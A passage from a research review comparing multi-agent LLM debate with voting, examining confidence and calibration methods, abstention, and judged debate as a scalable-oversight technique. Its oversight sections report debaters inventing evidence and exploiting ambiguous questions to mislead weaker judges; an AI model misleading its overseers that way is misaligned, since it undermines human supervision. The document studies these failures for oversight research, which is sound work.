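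Before the correction, software could read as few as 60% of the answers in some votes. After it, voting accuracy rose by up to 34 points, depending on the model. The difference between debate and voting was statistically significant for only four of the 23 models, with debate more accurate for two and voting for the other two.

The four knowledge tests show no sign of a trend either. Debate trailed the vote by the most on CommonsenseQA, the easiest test for a single model, and by the least on MMLU, the next easiest.

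Difficulty is a poor substitute for uncertainty, though, because a hard test includes questions the model gets wrong confidently as well as questions it is uncertain about. Debate could help on the uncertain questions and hurt on the others, producing the same tie. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* rules out the idea that debate helps simply because a test is harder, but it doesn't sort the questions within each test by uncertainty.

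### Rare facts

Obscure facts are the most obvious case of uncertainty, but the debate studies discussed so far hardly test them. None compares debate with a vote using the same amount of compute on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions built to be difficult for its models. The two biography experiments come closest, but they ask about notable computer scientists and don't sort them by how well known they are.

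Debate may help little on such questions. If a model produces the right name in one sample out of ten, three agents will all start without it 73% of the time, and reading one another's made-up answers is unlikely to supply it. In the remaining cases, debate could help only if the model recognises a name that it seldom recalls. A test on SimpleQA could check whether it does by inserting the right name into one peer's answer and a wrong but plausible name into another's.

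TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, would test the opposite problem, where a model's samples agree on a false answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* includes 817 of its questions in multiple-choice form but compares methods only over the whole set. A useful comparison would separate the questions on which the model's samples disagree from those on which they all repeat the misconception.

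### Ambiguous and unanswerable questions

No controlled test discussed so far measures whether debate helps models recognise a question that has no single answer. Qian's debates on opinion questions come closest, but they measure only whether agents changed their positions. A proper test would need to score answers differently, giving credit for asking about a missing detail or saying that nobody knows.

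Debate could help or hurt. In the example of the dog and the prednisone dose, an agent that notices the dog's weight is missing could alert the others. But if two agents assume a weight and calculate a dose, the third may accept their assumption, and even if it doesn't, a majority vote would discard its request for more information.

### Forecasts

The uncertainty in forecasting questions is more useful to researchers because nobody knows the answer when the model responds, but later events reveal it. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Three models gave probabilities, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then gave new probabilities. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

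The score was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the forecast probability of the actual outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693.

| Group | Information | Before exchange | After exchange | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | the same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
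| Three copies of one model | the same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

The improvement in the first row is small, equivalent to raising the typical probability on the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The p-value is also uncorrected for the four comparisons. Multiplying it by four, a common correction, gives 0.07.

A second chance to answer doesn't easily explain the mixed groups' result, because copies of one model also had one and their forecasts became slightly worse. If the two results were independent, the difference between mixed and identical groups with the same information would be about 2.5 standard errors. This fits the argument that different models can improve each other's forecasts more than copies of one model can.

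The baseline contains three forecasts and the debate six, and no group of different models revised their forecasts without seeing each other's. Another simple comparison would be an average of the opening forecasts. Models may just move towards the middle of the group after seeing each other's forecasts, and averaging could do that without a debate.

Schneider and Schramm expected agents with different information to benefit most from debate, since each had facts to share. But the background information didn't significantly improve even the independent forecasts, so the experiment couldn't test that idea. They don't report whether the gain was larger on questions where the opening forecasts were near 50% or far apart. Sorting the questions by those forecasts would directly test whether debate helps more when uncertainty is higher, provided the baseline used a fresh set of forecasts.

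*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) uses 250 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket and supplies up to 20 documents with each. It scores forecasts by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% scores 0.25. Ordinary debate scored 0.18 in one set of results and 0.24 in another, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Because the agents are given documents, these questions test how well they use evidence as much as how they handle gaps in their own knowledge.

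## Confidence during and after debate

In an ordinary debate, an agent reads its peers' answers without knowing how confident the peers were, and the wording reveals little because hallucinations also sound confident. Several research groups have therefore attached a confidence score to each answer, so that agents can give more weight to confident answers than to guesses. Confidence matters again after the debate, when a user has to decide whether to trust the result and the most obvious sign of reliability is agreement among the agents.

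### Telling agents how sure their peers are

*DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas and Wang, 2024; published at EMNLP 2025) added confidence scores to debates between three copies of a small model. It tested two ways of estimating each agent's uncertainty from its token probabilities after each round. Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability across possible next tokens, averaged over the whole response. TokenSAR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning, so doubt about a name counts for more than doubt about a linking word.

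In the next round, the software passes these estimates on in one of two ways. It can print a rating from 1 to 10 beside each response. If agent i has uncertainty u(i) and there are n agents, then

rating(i) = (5n − 1) × (1/u(i)) ÷ Σ(1/u(j)) + 1/n

rounded to a whole number. The average rating is about 5. Uncertainties of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 give ratings of 7, 4 and 4.

Alternatively, the software can change the model's attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. It multiplies the weights on each agent's response by 1/u(i), then rescales them so that their total across the responses stays the same. If the three responses each started with a weight of 0.20, the most confident agent's response would end up with 0.30 and the other two with 0.15 each.

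Both methods show which agent is most confident, but not whether any agent is actually sure. Three agents would all get ratings of 5 whether they were all guessing or all knew the answer. This is a serious limitation for uncertain questions, where all the agents may be guessing.

Yoffe and colleagues also tested an ideal uncertainty measure, which uses the answer key to assign low uncertainty to right answers and high uncertainty to wrong ones. The table shows average accuracy on MMLU, GSM8K, arithmetic and TruthfulQA. Ordinary debate scored 53% with Mistral-7B and 63% with Llama-3-8B.

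| How agents received the estimates | Mistral, entropy | Mistral, TokenSAR | Mistral, ideal | Llama, entropy | Llama, ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating in the prompt | 54% | 53% | 57% | 63% | 67% |
| Attention to peers' responses | 54% | 54% | 64% | 63% | 73% |
| Attention to all responses, including the agent's own | 55% | 54% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

With attention to all responses, the ideal measure raised Mistral's score by 14 points, while entropy raised it by two. For Llama, entropy's gain was about a ninth of the ideal measure's. Entropy's small gains are uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap with those for ordinary debate. The intervals also reflect only variation between repeated runs on the same 100 questions per test, not variation from the choice of questions.

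Entropy did poorly because it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. It was lower for a right answer than for a wrong one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On TruthfulQA, the test that comes closest to measuring shared misconceptions, adjusting attention based on entropy left Mistral's score at 60% and raised Llama's from 52% to 56%.

The ideal measure also exaggerates what better confidence estimates could achieve, because it is based on which agents are actually right. Estimates based on a model's own beliefs couldn't reliably identify those agents when the model holds a misconception. The study also doesn't compare its debates with a vote, so it doesn't show that adding confidence makes debate worth the extra computation.

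In a later test by another group, a two-agent version of DebUnc did worse than plain debate on all five datasets (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026, *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*). On MMLU, plain debate scored 4.4 points above the best single agent and DebUnc 2.4 points above. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, plain debate scored 4.8 points below the best single agent and DebUnc 20.3 points below. The group that ran the test developed a competing method. Also, a vote between two agents can't settle a disagreement, so the original three-agent design might have done better.

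### Training agents to express and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues trained agents to give accurate confidence ratings and to respond sensibly to their peers' ratings. Each agent rates its answer from 0 to 10, and the training rewards right answers and ratings that match correctness. An agent receives a lower reward for rating a wrong answer 9 than for rating it 5. The researchers combined this training with their method of selecting varied opening answers, in this case choosing five from ten candidates.

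Five copies of a model debated for five rounds. The table shows average accuracy over six test sets: GSM8K, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, GPQA and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Plain debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Majority vote | 74.3% | 68.4% |
| Debate with varied opening answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied answers, training without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
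| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied answers and trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The full method beat plain debate by 5.7 points with Qwen and 4.1 with Llama, but it beat the vote by only 1.7 and 2.4. Even that comparison favors the debate, because the vote uses five answers from the untrained model while the debate generates at least 25 from a trained one. Training on right answers could have improved the model's opening answers too. A vote over the trained model's answers would show how much the debate added, but Zhu and colleagues don't report one.

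The fairest test of confidence is the comparison with agents that started from varied answers but trained without the confidence reward. The reward added about two points with Qwen and one with Llama, and it helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. So trained confidence seems to improve debate a little. But it did almost nothing for broad factual knowledge. On MMLU, the full method scored 76.9% with Qwen, against 76.4% for the vote, and 71.3% with Llama, against 71.1%.

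The case for varied opening answers is weaker. On MMLU, debate that started from varied answers scored about two points below the vote with both models. Zhu and colleagues report that, for Qwen, selecting for variety raised the share of questions with at least one right opening answer from 79% to 91%. But the average number of distinct answers per question rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. If both figures cover the same questions, almost three-quarters of the additional answers must have been right, which is surprising for answers that a model gives so rarely.

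Zhu and colleagues also measured the correlation between the number of distinct opening answers and the gain from plain debate. Over 26,624 debates, it was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama. With that many debates, neither correlation is likely to be pure chance, but the number of distinct answers explains less than 1% of the variation in the gain, so it is a very poor guide to which questions debate will improve.

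### Separating disagreement from noise

An agent may give varying answers because it is unstable, while two stable agents may simply disagree. Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Gain, Aleatoric Cost*, measure these separately by asking each agent the same question several times in every round. If p(i) is the distribution of agent i's answers and p̄ is the average over N agents, then

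H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(p(i))] + (1/N) Σ H(p(i))

The left side is the total uncertainty. The term in square brackets is the disagreement between agents. Qiao and colleagues call this *epistemic uncertainty* and treat it as reducible, because exchanging information could resolve it. The last term is the average spread of each agent's own answers, which they call *aleatoric uncertainty* and treat as noise.

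Suppose two agents answer a question with options X and Y. If one always answers X and the other always answers Y, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is reducible. If each agent instead picks X half the time, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is noise.

These names can mislead on factual questions. If two copies of a model lack information about a birthplace, both will guess, and their uncertainty counts as noise even though a reference book could remove it. Two copies that confidently give the same false answer have no uncertainty of either kind. The split indicates whether agents have different answers to exchange, not whether any of those answers is correct. Qiao and colleagues used mathematics problems and acknowledge that the interpretation is a practical one.

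In the researchers' debates, disagreement generally fell from round to round, whether or not the agents settled on the right answer. Debates succeeded when each agent's own answers also stayed stable. The researchers therefore added two incentives to the agents' training, giving less weight to responses that the model itself found improbable and rewarding an agent when its response made its peers more accurate in the next round.

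The new incentives mainly helped the weaker agent in a team of two different Qwen models. After five rounds, it averaged 54.8% on five mathematics tests without training, 60.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 66.5% with the new incentives. Its opening answers did not improve, averaging 38.8% without training and 37.6% with it. It learned to make better use of the stronger agent's answers, possibly by copying them more reliably. The stronger agent hardly changed, so a user who already has the stronger model gains little. With two copies of the same model, the gain was only about two points.

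### Why agreement after debate can mislead

Suppose five agents split three to two on each of 100 questions, and the majority is right on 60 of them. A user who treats the majority's share of the vote as the group's confidence gets 60%, which matches the majority's accuracy. The agents then debate, and on every question the minority adopts the majority's answer.

| | Before debate | After debate |
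|---|---|---|
| Vote | 3–2 | 5–0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence, read from the vote | 60% | 100% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0 points | 40 points |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The group's answers are the same, but confidence has risen by 40 points and calibration has become much worse.

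If all the questions were like this, the user could learn to treat a unanimous vote as having a 60% chance of being right. But suppose there are another 100 questions on which all five agents agreed from the start, and they are right on 90 of them. Before the debate, the votes distinguish the two groups of questions. Afterward, all 200 votes are unanimous and 150 are right. If a user accepts only unanimous answers, 10% of the accepted answers would be wrong before the debate and 25% after it. Adjusting the final confidence can't recover which group a question came from, but a record of the opening votes would preserve that information.

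Real debates don't usually remove all disagreement, but Batra and colleagues found an increase in unanimous wrong answers, which suggests that debate can reduce it. Because models share many errors, even the opening votes are an imperfect guide to whether an answer is correct. *The Value of Variance* proposes measuring uncertainty within each agent, between agents and in the final output, and reports that these measures reliably indicate when a debate has failed.

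### Token probabilities and the agent's role

Token probabilities could indicate reliability without depending on agreement. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) examined whether these probabilities reflect the quality of an agent's reasoning. In their debates about how to score student essays, one GPT-4o-mini agent built a case and another criticised it. A GPT-5-mini judge rated both agents' reasoning and flagged serious failures, such as invented evidence.

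The builder's token probabilities matched the judge's ratings better than those of the critic, whose job is to find errors. The average correlation was 0.34 for the builder and 0.18 for the critic. A measure based on these probabilities also identified serious failures better for the builder, ranking a failed response as less certain than a sound one 80% of the time, compared with 63% for the critic. The same probability score may therefore need to be interpreted differently for each role.

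These figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest correlation for each role and rating. The experiments also relate confidence to a judge's opinion of the reasoning, not to whether an answer was correct. The paper proposes tests on factual questions but reports results only for essays, so the difference between roles may not apply to factual debates.

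### Combining the agents' confidence

Elahi and colleagues tried to produce one reliable confidence score for the whole debate. Two agents answer separately, read each other's reasoning once and answer again, so there are four answers, each with its own confidence. The researchers' main method has three steps:

1. It adjusts each agent's confidence to match the agent's accuracy on a set of questions with known answers.
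2. It replaces an agent's opening answer with the revised one only if the agent's confidence rose by more than a set threshold.
3. It combines the two remaining answers. If they agree, the combined confidence is higher than either alone. If they disagree, the more confident answer wins, with reduced confidence.

When two agents agree with confidences c₁ and c₂, the basic formula is

combined confidence = c₁c₂ ÷ [c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)]

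If two agents are each 80% sure of the same answer, treating their answers as independent evidence gives a combined confidence of 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%. But their answers are not independent after they have read each other's reasoning.

To correct for this, Elahi and colleagues convert the confidences to log-odds, ln(c ÷ (1 − c)), add them and multiply the sum by a discount fitted on questions with known answers. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings. Its median was 0.65, which lowers the combined confidence of the two agents in the example from 94% to 86%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 10.0 to 5.5 points when the confidences came from token probabilities, and from 11.2 to 6.3 points when the agents stated them.

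This is fairly direct evidence that agreement after debate deserves less weight than independent agreement. Discounting it lowers confidence but doesn't change which answers rank as most reliable. The discount also assumes that new questions resemble those used to fit it, so one fitted on easy questions could leave a system overconfident on obscure ones.

The method improved the ranking, though not in every case. Elahi and colleagues ranked each system's answers by confidence and measured average accuracy as the system withheld more and more of the least certain ones. The median gain over debating only after a disagreement was 2.4 points with token probabilities and 2.2 with stated confidence. Combining only the opening answers worked less well, so the revised answers contained useful information. But that comparison uses two answers instead of four, and two more independent answers might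 have helped as much as the revised ones.

Better confidence did not come with more accurate answers. On MMLU, plain debate scored 4.4 points above the best single agent, while the combined method scored 1.9 points above that agent with token probabilities and 3.4 with stated confidence.

### A statistical limit on errors

*Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) presents a fact-checking method that guarantees a limit on the share of accepted claims that are false. The method lowers a claim's score when the agents disagree about it and accepts only claims that score above a threshold. A procedure called Learn-Then-Test chooses the threshold using claims whose truth is already known. It keeps a threshold only if the results on those claims would be unlikely with an error rate above the limit.

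For example, suppose the limit is 2% and a threshold accepts 149 known claims, all of them true. If the real error rate were above 2%, the chance that all 149 would be true is less than 5%, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.049. With fewer than 149 claims, even a perfect record could not certify the threshold at the 5% level.

When the limit on false claims was set at 2% of those accepted, the method accepted 71.7% of true claims, compared with 47.4% for simpler baselines. In a document with 600 true claims, it would accept about 430 of them instead of 284, and could also accept about nine false claims instead of six.

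Such a guarantee doesn't require the agents' mistakes to be independent. If the agents share a false belief, the disagreement penalty won't lower its score, but the resulting errors will appear among the claims whose truth is known and raise the threshold. If shared errors are common even among the highest-scoring claims, there may be no threshold that meets the guarantee, and the system would have to decline every claim.

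The guarantee also assumes that the known claims are labeled correctly and are a random sample of the kind of claims the system will later face. The limit applies to the average across all accepted claims, not to each topic. If 95% of the accepted claims concern famous people and 1% of those are false, the system could stay within a 2% limit even if the other 5% concerned obscure people and 21% of those were false.

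### Declining to answer

Whether a system should answer depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and declining scores zero, the system should answer only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. In the example with 200 questions, a system that used the opening votes would answer the 100 unanimous ones and earn 90 − 30 = 60 points. The debate made none of the answers worse, but it made every vote unanimous, so the system could no longer use the votes to decide which questions to decline. It would answer all 200 and earn 150 − 150 = 0 points.

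Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, tested whether systems decline to answer when they should. One of their baselines is a debate in which agents argue for preset positions. The table shows results with GPT-4.1. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on answerable questions, and the second is the share of unanswerable questions that the system declined. KUQ contains questions about known unknowns, and AVeriTeC contains claims to check, some of which lack enough evidence to support or refute them.

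| Test | One answer | Self-consistency | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 88.0%, 47.6% | 89.1%, 50.0% | 90.7%, 44.0% |
| KUQ | 71.8%, 81.2% | 72.4%, 79.6% | 72.0%, 77.4% |
| AVeriTeC | 68.4%, 27.6% | 68.7%, 25.6% | 66.0%, 37.2% |
| MMLU, with unanswerable questions | 85.8%, 42.0% | 86.0%, 50.4% | 86.4%, 58.4% |

Models declined more of the unanswerable questions with debate than with a single answer on AVeriTeC and MMLU, but fewer on TruthfulQA and KUQ. The TruthfulQA percentages fit a set of 84 unanswerable questions, so the difference there is only three questions. The KUQ result is more consistent, since all three models tested declined fewer questions with debate. The drop was 9.0 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 10.4 for Mistral-NeMo. Agents that have to argue for a position may be less likely to conclude that nobody knows, so a peer debate without preset positions might give different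 results.

Declining more often can also reduce accuracy on answerable questions. Another baseline, in which several models work together to find gaps in their knowledge, correctly declined 63.2% of the unanswerable MMLU questions with GPT-4.1, more than debate did. But its accuracy on the answerable ones was 74.1%, compared with 86.4% for debate.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues propose a method that also uses two agents, but the agents discuss perspectives on the question instead of defending answers to it. For instance, a model asked who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is tends to name Quasimodo, the character in Victor Hugo's novel, but considering the question as history brings up real people. If the answers from different perspectives conflict, the system declines to give a definite one. With GPT-4.1, it correctly declined 96.4% of the unanswerable TruthfulQA questions, compared with 77.4%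 when a single agent chose the perspectives without feedback.

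## Debate before a judge, and debate used to check claims

A judged debate succeeds when the judge picks the true answer, even if the debaters knew it from the start. In many experiments, the debaters also have evidence that the judge lacks. Researchers designed these experiments to study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do, a problem called scalable oversight. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about questions that no model can answer.

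### When only the debaters can read the source

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a story and argued for three rounds, one for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both could quote from it, and software marked a quote as verified only if it matched the text. The judge saw the arguments and quotes but not the story.

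For comparison, the researchers also used a set-up called consultancy, in which the judge questioned a single adviser. The adviser argued for the right answer in half of the sessions and for the wrong one in the other half.

| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| One adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The story itself | 93% | about 89% (from an earlier study) |

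Debate clearly helped, but much of the help came from the quotes. The model judge did better with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments together, and worse with arguments alone. Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, and in two-thirds of those cases the debater defending the correct answer had picked poor quotes.

The sotorasib question shows why debate can help when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't. If the judge has no idea whether the drug targets G12C or G12D, the odds are 1 to 1. The debater arguing for G12C can quote the line of the drug's label that names the target. If a verified quote of that kind is nine times as likely to turn up for a true answer as for a false one, the odds become 9 to 1, and the judge can be 90% sure that the answer is G12C.

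If the label is unavailable and neither debater remembers the target, each can still write a fluent account of how the drug binds to its assigned mutant. If these accounts would look much the same whichever answer was true, the odds stay at 1 to 1. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, a debater on the wrong side could invent a different story, and that a judge who hadn't read the original would have no way to notice. They add that facts a model holds only in its parameters are hard to cite or verify.

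### The same procedure without a hidden text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA, the judge and the debaters had the same material. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models judged.

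Debate beat the single adviser on both the hidden-article tasks and the text-only tasks without one. Against a judge that answered with no help at all, the results were less favourable:

| Judge | Debate against no help, article hidden | Debate against no help, nothing hidden (text only) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no clear difference (p = 0.1) |
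| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

On the hidden-article tasks, every judge did best when it read the article directly. Debate only partly made up for not having the article, so it is unnecessary when the judge can be given the source.

When no text is hidden from the judge, the judge starts with more of the relevant knowledge, so there is less to gain from debate. The debaters also have no text they can use to prove a point. Whether they can help then depends on how much more relevant knowledge they have than the judge. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judged debates between copies of itself, the debaters had no knowledge that it couldn't in principle recall alone, and it did worse after the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an earlier 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues as finding that, without a hidden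 text, debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

When a debater can read an article hidden from the judge, or knows more than the judge, it has access to the answer and the problem is conveying it to the judge. Uncertainty that every model shares is different, because if no model knows a birthplace or a date, a debater assigned to defend an answer has to make up its support.

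Kenton and colleagues read the transcripts of 12 TruthfulQA debates in which the judge reached the wrong verdict. In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater on the wrong side exploited a convenient reading. In another, the judge would have needed outside information to decide. Only one of the 12 errors was a plain mistake of logic by the judge, compared with 11 of 12 on a test of formal reasoning.

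#### How good is the adviser?

An adviser that must argue for the wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline for debate, because a judge that always believes it scores 50%. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at advisers that argued for the answer they would choose themselves. These advisers chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and 84% of the text-only questions without one, so a judge that always believed them would have scored the same.

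Debate lost its advantage when the researchers compared the adviser with a debate in which one debater argued for its own choice and the other had to oppose it. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate with the adviser. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with both, and the weaker judges did better with the adviser. Debate was much better at alerting judges when the stronger model had chosen wrongly, but it also led them to reject that model's right answers more often.

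That trade-off is reasonable for researchers who want to train a model without rewarding its mistakes. But a user who only wants the right answer would have done at least as well on these tests by asking the stronger model.

### Human judges and disputed claims

COVID-19 claims are a harder test, because many people already hold strong views about them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views of the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Each person gave an answer, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, then answered again. Both the debaters and the adviser had reference sources to cite.

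| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One adviser, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Debate, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| One adviser, mainstream views | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Debate, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| One adviser, sceptical views | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The 15.2% improvement given in the abstract for judges with mainstream views is the gap in accuracy between debate and the adviser after the sessions. Debate itself raised these judges' accuracy by 6.9 points. For sceptical judges, the 4.7-point gap between the two methods could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

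The adviser again argued for the wrong side about half the time. Adding up the published subgroups shows that people were right in 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If those rates held, an adviser that was right 70% of the time would have produced

0.70 × 84% + 0.30 × 37% ≈ 70%,

the same accuracy as debate. An adviser more reliable than that would have done better. Debate therefore looks most attractive on questions where a single model is often wrong, provided the debaters still have good evidence to cite. The study has no group that read the sources without any debate, so it can't separate the value of the arguments from the value of the sources.

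Debate also left people with more sensible confidence. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consulting one adviser. The score after consulting one adviser was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering "50%".

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 human judges and no hidden text. The topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true and a false statement, and each participant judged one debate or adviser session. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with one adviser.

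The gain is less impressive than it looks, because this group started well below the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages fit 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. If the debate had only left everyone guessing, the score would still have risen by almost nine points. The final 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance. The adviser's group began at 51%, so a shift to guessing would not have raised its score.

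After the debate, the researchers also asked some people about a related claim to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as a transfer of the benefit, although the published p-value is 1.0. A weighted vote among several people who had read the debate gave the best result, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Model judges improved less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both models were far more accurate than the human judges before reading the debates, so they had less to learn from them and could be talked out of more correct answers.

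### Competing, agreeing and collaborating

Perhaps debaters mislead the judge because they are told to win. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares three sets of instructions. In competitive debate, two models argue for opposing verdicts before a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, which follows the peer debates of Du and colleagues, the models revise their answers towards agreement. In collaborative debate, each model looks for evidence the other has missed, concedes correct points, checks its quotes against the text, points out weaknesses in its own case and states its confidence. A judge then decides.

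The task was to find errors in GPT-4's answers. In the fact-verification set, GPT-4 had checked claims against supplied evidence. In the answerability set, it had decided whether a factual question could be answered, which is close to recognising what nobody knows.

The main score is F2, which combines precision P (the share of flagged answers that really are faulty) and recall R (the share of faulty answers that the system flags):

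F2 = 5PR ÷ (4P + R)

It gives recall more weight, so a missed error lowers it more than a false alarm does. The table shows one group of runs, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as the pair and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The counts of missed errors and false alarms are inferred from the published scores, which imply 85 faulty answers in the first set and 87 in the second.

| Method | Fact verification, F2 | Missed, false alarms | Answerability, F2 | Missed, false alarms |
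|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 82.8 | 10, 38 | 74.7 | 19, 39 |
| Llama-3.1-70B alone | 85.2 | 7, 40 | 70.0 | 25, 33 |
| Competitive debate | 63.7 | 32, 23 | 40.8 | 55, 12 |
| Consensus-seeking debate | 85.5 | 6, 43 | 80.3 | 13, 39 |
| Collaborative debate | 85.5 | 5, 48 | 83.3 | 9, 42 |

Collaborative debate has the highest F2 on answerability and ties for the highest on fact verification. But on fact verification it made 53 wrong verdicts, more than either model alone and only two fewer than competitive debate. Its F2 on that task was high because it flagged nearly every answer as faulty. On a set of 140 answers, a checker that called every one faulty would score 88.5. The improvement on answerability is more convincing. Compared with GPT-4o-mini alone, collaborative debate caught ten more errors and raised only three more false alarms.

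Over ten runs, collaborative debate averaged 85.1 on fact verification and 76.1 on answerability, compared with 82.3 and 75.1 for the better single model on each task. When GPT-4o-mini debated with a much weaker Mistral model, its answerability score fell to 69.2, from 75.1 alone. That drop was larger than the gain from a good partner on either task.

Competitive debate scored poorly with every pair on these two tasks. It did worst when GPT-4o-mini debated the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scoring 21.8 on fact verification and 13.6 on answerability. Chen and colleagues found invented evidence and overconfident claims in the transcripts. Scores rose when they held competitive debates only if the two models' first answers differed, as the collaborative method does, but remained below those of the collaborative method.

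#### What perfect pooling would achieve

Chen and colleagues measured how much two models could gain from each other by imagining a judge that is right whenever either model is right. Only the errors that both models make would remain. If one model is wrong on 30 answers, the other on 35, and both on 18, this judge would reduce the better model's errors from 30 to 18, or by 40%. Across all their pairs of models and tasks, the reduction ranged from 18% to 77%.

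This figure overstates the models' unused knowledge because chance inflates it, as it does recoverable headroom. If two models answered by tossing coins, each would be wrong half the time and both would be wrong a quarter of the time, so perfect pooling would remove 50% of their errors.

#### The comparison at equal cost

Chen and colleagues also tested single models with more samples. At about 14,700 tokens per answer, collaborative debate scored higher than a vote over 14 samples from either model. A vote that drew on both models levelled off at an average F2 of about 82 over the three tasks, even with 28 calls. Collaborative debate averaged 86.3 in the single set of runs and 83.5 over ten runs, so its lead over the two-model vote was about 1.5 to 4 points.

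This is one of the few results in favour of debate at equal compute, and it uses two different models on a task where they often disagree. But F2 favours methods that flag more answers, and a majority vote isn't designed to do so. A fairer baseline would flag an answer whenever a certain share of the samples marked it as faulty, with the share chosen on separate questions to maximise F2. The collaborative method also makes several changes at once, including quote checking and stated confidence, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of cooperative instructions.

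#### Why competition need not inform the judge

The theory behind these experiments adds up evidence much as the Sotorasib example did, but with logarithms, so that multiplying odds becomes addition:

Λ = Λ₀ + l(A) + l(B)

Λ₀ is the judge's log-odds before the debate, and l(A) and l(B) are how much the two debaters' messages should shift it. A message that is equally likely whichever answer is true contributes 0.

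If the judge ignores whatever the debaters write, neither debater can gain by being informative, so both may as well produce empty rhetoric. The judge is then right to ignore them, and nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. It exists in any game of "cheap talk", where sending a message carries no penalty, even if the message is false. Chen and colleagues use this to prove that the worst equilibrium of competitive debate leaves an ideal judge exactly as likely to err as before the debate.

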